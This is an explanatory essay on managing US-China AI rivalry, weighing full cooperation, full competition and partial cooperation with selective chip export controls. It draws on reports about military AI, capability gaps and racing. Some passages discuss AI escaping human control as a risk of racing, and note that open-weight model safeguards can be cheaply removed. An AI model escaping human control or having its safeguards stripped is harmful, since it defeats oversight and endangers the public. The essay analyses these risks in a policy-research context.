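# Three options for managing AI between the United States and China: full cooperation, full competition, and partial cooperation with selective export controls

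## The two powers, the chips and the military uses of AI

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence, and each worries about what the other's armed forces will do with it. Their governments have three ways of managing the rivalry. Under full cooperation, they would accept joint limits on advanced AI and check that both sides kept to them. Under full competition, they would accept no limits, and each would build as fast as it could. Partial cooperation combines a few narrow agreements on shared dangers with continued US controls on selected chips and tools. The case for each option depends on who makes the hardware, what armies want from AI, and how far apart the two countries are in developing it, which is the most disputed of the three.

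### From chips to models

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Most compute comes from AI chips, processors that perform many simple multiplications at once and that companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

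No country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself.

| Link in the chain | Leading firms outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | SiCarrier, AMEC, NAURA, SMEE |

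China's worst shortage is in chipmaking tools. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and US-led restrictions keep those machines out of China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese factories therefore print advanced chips in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises the price of the rest. But he also described the industry as fast-growing. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips took nearly 41% of it in 2025. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

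China has electricity to spare. By Chan's figures, it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power lets China run inefficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, drones and missiles and in parts of chipmaking machines. Beijing has slowed their export before, so either country can hurt the other's industry.

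American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Stanford University's AI Index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese total. But according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's researchers cautioned that private figures probably understate China's spending because much of the money comes through the state.

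### What armies do with AI

Military AI includes both small programs that recognise a tank in a photograph and the large general models that companies sell to the public. A country that leads in one does not necessarily lead in the other.

The least controversial use is intelligence analysis. Satellites now photograph the whole surface of the Earth several times a day, and no staff of human analysts could look at all the images. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Michael O'Hanlon expected software to do much of the tracking of the other side's ships and units. Targeting support goes further by proposing what to strike. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with software that marked vehicles and people in drone video for an analyst to check.

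A third use is in drones. The American "Replicator" initiative set out to field large numbers of them in the air and at sea, and O'Hanlon expected AI to coordinate such machines in swarms.

In cyber operations, a model searches an opponent's software for flaws and writes code to exploit them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, cited break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn. According to press accounts, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A military unit could attack a port or a power grid in much the same way.

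Militaries can also use AI in command decisions. O'Hanlon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam in which hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones arrive almost together. Officers could not assign interceptors quickly enough, so software would have to make the assignments or at least recommend them. In November 2024, the two presidents pledged to keep the most serious command decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, under human control.

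The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term "intelligentized" warfare (*zhinenghua*) for the kind of war it expects AI to bring. Chinese military writers describe it as the stage after mechanized warfare, which was fought with engines and armour, and "informatized" warfare, which added sensors and networks. In an intelligentized force, AI takes part in sensing, planning and fighting throughout, and the advantage goes to the side that understands the battle and decides faster. The government's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon, so the term refers more to a goal and a theory of victory than to the PLA today.

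It is harder to establish which AI systems the PLA has fielded. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET at Georgetown University, draws on thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether the products arrived or worked. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to extend its lead, describes Chinese models as a serious and growing threat. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, introduced its translation of that assessment with a summary that is more restrained on military use. According to the summary, Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy needs and slow responses have kept the PLA from deploying them widely.

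Washington is in a hurry too. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, which holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* criticized the budget for not matching the strategy.

### How far apart the two countries are

The best public models in December 2026 are American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its general index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 47. Estimates of the size of the American lead depend heavily on who is measuring.

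Most researchers measure China's lag by how many months ago an American company had a model as good as China's best one now. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, on data running to the end of 2025. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published two estimates since. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that the June model from Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

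Other people compare test scores directly, and by that measure the two countries look nearly level. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of that size as the smallest on record. The Bloomberg figure comes from a single public test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

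Small percentages like these are poor evidence of parity, because a test cannot separate good models once they all get nearly everything right. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 41.7% and 78%. Developers can also tune a model to a test whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models (which include most of the leading Chinese ones) four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

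Hacking ability matters most to the military question, and American officials and researchers publicly disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee was writing that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Its main evidence was Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which an American developer had judged comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Mythos Preview is an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months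 behind on cyber* gives that lag for another Zhipu release, GLM-5.3.

These two accounts are closer than they sound, because a model that matches one from five months ago is five months behind, not at parity. The Committee's stronger point is that anybody can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, whereas the American developer could choose who got Mythos.

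The US lead may have grown again since the autumn. In late November, Tom's Hardware put it at up to nine months, citing tighter US rules on renting compute to Chinese firms and better American defences against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat, so the new method may explain part of the apparent widening. Six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for general ability, but it covers only released models, and developers on either side may have better ones they haven't released.

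The two countries also have somewhat different priorities. American companies and their investors put most of their money into frontier AI. Chinese policymakers, in Chan's account, care less about reaching human-level general AI than about getting useful AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, which is the aim of a national programme called "AI Plus". Scarce chips reinforce this focus, since a firm that cannot train the largest model has a strong reason to make a smaller one cheap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes a cycle in which developers around the world adopt free Chinese models and build on them, and the improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

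The contrast is not absolute, since DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about general AI, and the American company Waymo is among the world leaders in self-driving cars. But it matters for military power, because an army gains from AI that it has installed, tested and trained its people to use. A country with second-best models and a huge robotics and drone industry might do this before a country with better models.

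### Who grants licences and who speaks for each government

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. BIS decides which items need a licence for which destinations, and it can approve applications, refuse them or attach conditions. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations, including Zhipu, that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without BIS's permission. Some rules also cover products that foreign companies make with American technology, so BIS can restrict sales of some chips made in Taiwan.

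Several parts of the American government speak for themselves on AI in general. The president and his White House advisers set the overall policy. In July 2026 NDTV named David Sacks as the AI adviser, and he was arguing that heavy regulation would slow the country down. The State Department handles diplomacy, and the Pentagon decides how the armed forces use AI. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department like BIS, tests models. Congressional committees publish some of the most alarming assessments of China, but they do not speak for the administration.

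Xi Jinping has the final say in China. He leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The Foreign Ministry states China's positions abroad, and the Commerce Ministry handles China's export licences, including those for rare earths. The Wire China (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced AI models. The options went as far as barring public release.

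## What each of the three options means

Any policy on AI between the United States and China has to settle two matters, which commentators often treat as one. The first is agreement, meaning what the governments jointly limit or share, such as a cap on the size of new models, a promise about nuclear launch or a hotline for accidents. The second is denial, meaning what each government keeps from the other, such as chips, chipmaking tools or rare earths.

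| Option | Agreement: what the two states jointly limit or share | Denial: what each withholds from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Limits on advanced AI in general, with checks on both sides | Very little; most restrictions on AI trade end |
| Partial cooperation | A few defined matters, such as human control of nuclear launch | Selected items most useful for military or frontier AI |
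| Full competition | Nothing | Whatever would help the other |

Agreement and denial can change independently, so a government can sign an AI safety agreement while still refusing to sell chips. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the nuclear pledge of November 2024 the most significant result of official AI talks up to that point. The pledge did not loosen the American chip controls, which dated from October 2022. A year later, China undertook to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). That deal reduced denial, at least on paper, but put no limits on either country's AI.

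Across the three options, the more the two countries agree about AI's dangers, the less technology they withhold from each other. This leaves out two other combinations. The countries could trade AI technology freely with no agreement about its dangers, or they could limit AI jointly while still withholding technology from each other.

The three options are a simplification and do not come from any single author. In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made a similar distinction in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He expected the best near-term outcome to be somewhere between cooperation and "unbridled competition".

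Other writers divide the subject differently because they ask different questions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four scenarios: an internationally agreed halt, an American national project to win the race, a world in which governments mostly leave companies alone, and one in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They are mainly concerned with whether anyone can stop AI from escaping human control, so it matters to them whether governments or companies are racing. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, offers three American strategies for exports, mainly to countries such as the United Arab Emirates: keep the technology within a small club of allies, spread it widely, or use it as a bargaining tool. All three concern who is denied the technology and who is exempt. He calls his groupings crude, and the three options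 here are crude too.

### Each state chooses separately

Both governments must agree to a joint limit, so it can be no broader than the less willing one will accept. Each government can decide alone what to withhold and what not to buy. In May 2026, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* reported that Beijing had itself been restricting imports of American chips because it wanted Chinese companies to rely on Chinese suppliers.

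With three possible policies on each side, there are nine combinations.

| | China cooperates fully | China cooperates partially | China competes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cooperates fully | Match: checked joint limits, mostly open trade | Mismatch: narrow agreements; the US opens its trade further than China does | Mismatch: no agreement; the US supplies a rival that is racing |
| US cooperates partially | Mismatch: narrow agreements; China opens its trade further than the US does | Match: narrow agreements, selective controls | Mismatch: China turns down US proposals and withholds all it can |
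| US competes fully | Mismatch: no agreement; China supplies a rival that is racing | Mismatch: the US turns down Chinese proposals and withholds all it can | Match: no agreement, broad denial both ways |

The three options are stable when both governments follow the same one, in the sense that neither has to change course because the other is doing something different. A stable situation can still be dangerous, since two countries could race for years and end in a war. Full cooperation lasts only as long as each side can tell that the other is keeping its word.

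The mismatches in the top right and bottom left corners are the least likely to last. A government that opens its trade and offers restraint to a rival pursuing full competition gets no agreement and makes the rival stronger, so it will probably restrict trade and drop its restraint once it notices. The other four mismatches are milder. If one side wants full cooperation and the other wants only partial cooperation, they can still sign the narrow agreements, and the side that wanted more can accept this for some time.

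The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* contrasts the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats AI as a race, with the plan China published a few days later, which calls for international cooperation. The two governments' actions differ less than these official plans suggest. Washington has signed narrow agreements, and China has kept its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment, suspended but ready for use. Both governments therefore belong near the middle of the table, between full cooperation and full competition.

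Neither government is a single decision-maker, either. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry partly attributed Beijing's patience in November to the "different practices" of different American agencies. A president may want one cell of the table while his Commerce Department works towards another.

### Four neighbouring ideas

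Arms control limits weapons or their use. It could be part of full or partial cooperation, but some narrow agreements, such as one to set up a channel for reporting accidents, don't limit anything. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same October event as Sheehan that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over.

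Détente is a general easing of tension, and it can begin or end without any change in AI policy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* used the word to describe US-China relations in November 2026, the same week Washington tightened its chip controls.

Full competition in AI would cut only the trade and investment ties that help a rival's AI, whereas economic decoupling means cutting ties across whole economies. Under full competition, the United States and China could still trade coal and soybeans. They already treat non-sensitive goods separately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of these goods in each direction.

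Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response, and it is compatible with all three options. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in early December that Washington was not seeking the "strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The sabotage scenario in Barnett and Scher applies deterrence to AI. Each country slows its AI development without an agreement because it fears an attack on its projects.

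### Hard cases

In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, while holding back more advanced designs. This is not cooperation, because it relaxes restrictions without adding any agreement between the two countries. A purely competitive government might allow the same sales for the money. *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) notes that in August 2025 Washington made Nvidia and AMD hand over 15% of their revenue from AI chips sold to China as a condition of their licences. The H200 decision is an example of selective export controls, which are part of partial cooperation but can also exist without it. The decision has also changed less than the debate over it suggests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep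 humans in charge of military AI*.

In an exchange of chips for safety, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. A small exchange, such as a few export licences in return for a promise to test models, would still be partial cooperation. If the United States dropped most of its controls and both countries accepted broad limits with checks, the result would be full cooperation.

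The incident channel is harder to classify. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a line for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the American text calls a "super intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. That weekend, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China. Although both countries are racing, the channel counts as a minimal form of partial cooperation under the definition above, because they have agreed to share something. It resembles the line that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua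 University in Beijing notes that the Cold War line settled no basic dispute, though it sometimes gave leaders a few more hours to think. Anyone who reserves the word "cooperation" for actual restraint would classify the AI channel as part of full competition.

None of the three options fits a joint pause in which both countries stop training stronger models but keep all their current chip controls. The agreement would go far beyond partial cooperation, but the controls would be too broad for full cooperation. Such a pause is plausible, because the halt that Barnett and Scher favour would itself probably depend on governments controlling specialised chips. It is closest to full cooperation in terms of trust and military uncertainty, since each side would need to know what the other was building, but companies would still lose the trade that full cooperation would allow.

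### Two versions of the middle option

Writers in both countries recommend something between full competition and full cooperation, and they propose many of the same topics for talks, including testing models, reporting incidents, and keeping AI away from terrorists. But American writers usually want to keep export controls and leave them out of the talks, while Chinese writers usually want fewer controls as part of the arrangement.

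Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a typical American version. He proposes narrow talks on the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them, such as how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave before release. He would reject any deal that traded chips for safety, and he considers a grand bargain unrealistic and undesirable.

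RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about the talks themselves. Many safety techniques also make AI more capable. For instance, a test of whether a model can help with hacking could help someone train it to hack. It therefore suggests that risk-management procedures and incident reporting are safer subjects. It also accepts that helping a rival can be worthwhile, as when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches.

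Americans disagree about whether to tighten or loosen chip controls while pursuing AI safety talks with China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden and wants to pair the talks with tighter controls. It also quotes Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. The administration is closer to McGuire, at least in keeping the controls separate from the talks. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

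The Chinese versions also vary. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, accepts that competition will continue and asks for a modest pause on new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Chen and Chen want "selective safeguards combined with managed interdependence". They would have the United States protect military AI and classified data, a much shorter list than the present controls, and they prefer multilateral rules to unilateral restrictions. Their position therefore differs from the American one more than the wording suggests. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wants a narrow agenda, but AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes her as warning against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models,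 cloud services or scientific exchange.

One explanation for the difference, from an article in China-US Focus, is that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. On that view, a country that keeps adding controls has shown that the trust is missing. McGuire's less charitable explanation is that Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions. The explanations could both be true, and the official talks in Geneva in 2024 fit either. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

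Beijing has since become quieter about chips. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list of outcomes from the September summit, includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but does not mention export controls. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan attributes the change mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. For a few weeks, the Chinese government seemed closer than Chinese scholars to the American version of the middle option.

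On 16 November, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. An American who keeps controls outside the talks would see no contradiction between the two. Bessent described the agreement and confirmed in the same interview that chip restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). To a Chinese reader of Xiao, the new rules came at exactly the time she had asked Washington to avoid. China's Commerce Ministry said that the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own mineral restrictions.

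## Full competition: the argument for racing and the objections

The best-known case for full competition is American, and it rests on four claims:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that has it a large military advantage.
2. The country in front can keep its lead.
3. If one country holds back, its rival will exploit the chance.
4. Racing adds less danger than falling behind.

The argument requires all four claims. A country that could not keep a lead, for example, would have little reason to take risks to get one. None of the claims depends on who makes it, so an official in Beijing could make the same argument for a Chinese race.

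### Who wants a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an especially detailed case for racing in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to automate their own research, so that each generation of AI would help build a better one. He thought this "intelligence explosion" would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and that the free world's survival depended on the United States building it first.

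The argument reached Congress that November. The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon rating that would give the project national priority. They reasoned that whoever gets some technologies first gains an advantage, and that a lead in these would shift the balance of power. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

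A year later, the US-China Commission's public priorities had changed. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the commission's first recommendation for 2025 was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, and that it put a recommendation on the technology race in a classified annex.

The Trump administration calls AI a race, including in the title of its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and Trump's statement in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His policy has been less consistently competitive than his slogans, since he has also approved chip sales to China and agreed to the incident channel.

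AI companies also argue for racing, and they stand to gain from it. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this warning as an example of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Arguments for racing often include this belief, but a government could refuse every agreement with its rival and still regulate its own companies strictly.

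### The military advantage

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that technology can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, which had had plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

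Aschenbrenner's arithmetic implies that military technology would advance by at least ten years each calendar year. At that pace, the present American lead of six to nine months would be worth five to eight years of ordinary progress, a serious advantage but much smaller than the one in the Gulf War. He also argues, more speculatively, that a shorter lead could be enough. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, a few months might separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and superhuman hacking alone might then disable an opponent's forces.

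China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. A country that can destroy even one American city in retaliation has a strong deterrent, however badly it would do in the war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this deterrent too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

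The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued in a 2025 essay for RAND that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Like other sceptics, he also points out that a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it has any effect.

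Fearon has the stronger argument. An attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying almost every weapon, because the defender could retaliate with only a few. Building thousands of interceptors would take time, which China could use to add warheads. But he hasn't shown that AI would give no military advantage. Better hacking, targeting and drones could matter a great deal in a non-nuclear war. This smaller advantage is a good reason to want capable military AI, but a much weaker reason to risk a catastrophe to get it.

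### Keeping a lead

Theft is the most obvious threat to a lead, and Aschenbrenner takes it more seriously than most of his critics do. He thought that within a few years, American research methods might provide the same advantage as having 10 or even 100 times the computing power, yet someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. A trained model's weights are even easier to use, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. In 2024 he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could steal both the methods and the weights, and he wanted the companies to lock down immediately.

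Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any lockdown would be secure enough. Soviet spies got key information out of the original Manhattan Project. Extreme security would also discourage talented people from joining, and putting all the work in one place would make it easier to attack.

Stolen weights do little, though, for a country that has only enough chips to run a few copies of the model, and American companies have far more compute. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the same congressional commission found in November that the gap in computing power remains significant, mainly because of export restrictions.

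Leads also shrink without spying, because companies publish research and copy one another's products. Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems on one measure fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and he asks why anyone would give up lasting safety rules for so brief an advantage. The lead in months is a better guide than such percentages. It has averaged about seven months since 2023, which is short, but it has persisted.

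The United States' actual lead is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument because it is much closer to two months than to the two years or so he wanted. He wrote that with a two-month lead, the country would have "no margin at all for safety".

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to start racing to superintelligence once its leaders understood what was at stake, and he thought a treaty would not stop them. The Cold War superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, either government could gain that lead through a secret crash programme, and each would expect the other to try.

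Others think there is already evidence of Chinese ambition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to develop superintelligence. The institute concluded that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage.

But Alibaba's ambitions may not be the Party's. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that the large Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but that the idea drives neither Party policy nor most investment. The expert said private entrepreneurs and local governments want products that earn money now, especially factory robots. This is one unnamed person's account, though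 it fits the official emphasis on using AI across the economy.

Rendall and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at how the two governments behave. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it approved the H200 sales.

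Some of this evidence is getting weaker. In the summer, China's Commerce Ministry discussed curbs on foreign access to models, which would be a step towards the secrecy that has been missing. A government might also hide a real crash programme.

China could benefit from American restraint even if it is not racing. At six to nine months behind, it could catch up within a year by continuing at its present speed while American companies stood still. The evidence on China's intentions therefore counts heavily against the claim that the United States is in a desperate contest for superintelligence, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if the United States paused alone. That evidence also suggests that declaring a race is risky, because Chinese leaders who are not racing now may start if they believe the United States is. Trump's remarks give them reason to believe it.

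### Comparing the dangers

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy holds that falling behind is the greater danger. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, illustrate the reasoning with numbers. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape human control and threaten everyone's survival. If they do not build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, leading to either the same loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will choose the lower risk and build it.

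The answer changes easily. The 20% is a guess about what China will do, and if an agreement brought it below 10%, holding back would be safer. The calculation also assumes that conquest and extinction are equally bad. If China could be trusted to keep control of its system, anyone who thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance should prefer to wait. People have disagreed about such comparisons before. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than take that chance. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view.

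Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of losing control of AI. He thinks a neck-and-neck race would be the most dangerous situation, and he wants the United States to have a long lead so that it can use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion. Under his plan, once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules.

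Rendall and colleagues see several problems with this plan. China would have to do nothing while the United States gained the power to disarm it. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign that the present one does. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The "triple risk" in the paper's title is that the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms competitions, but loss of control is new. Racing makes it more likely by taking time and money away from safety research, discouraging joint work between the two countries, and keeping the public from learning about the risks. One careless developer is enough to cause a loss of control, whichever country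 is ahead.

A race could still be the lesser evil if the risk of losing control were very small, but researchers disagree widely about how large it is. In the large surveys that Roussel and colleagues rely on, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions, and nobody can reliably measure the risk, but they still put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to go faster.

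### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then ask what those governments would do.

China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, since a limited attack might look safer than waiting. There are three ways the United States might avoid an attack, none of them attractive. China might fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race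 would be close and neither country would have time to be careful.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. It could stop China from keeping up by spying on the American project, but that would give China more reason to attack.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, enough to defeat every foreign army, losing control of it would be extremely dangerous. The AI would probably also have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and that would leave less time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, a few people would hold power that no court or legislature could check, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend.

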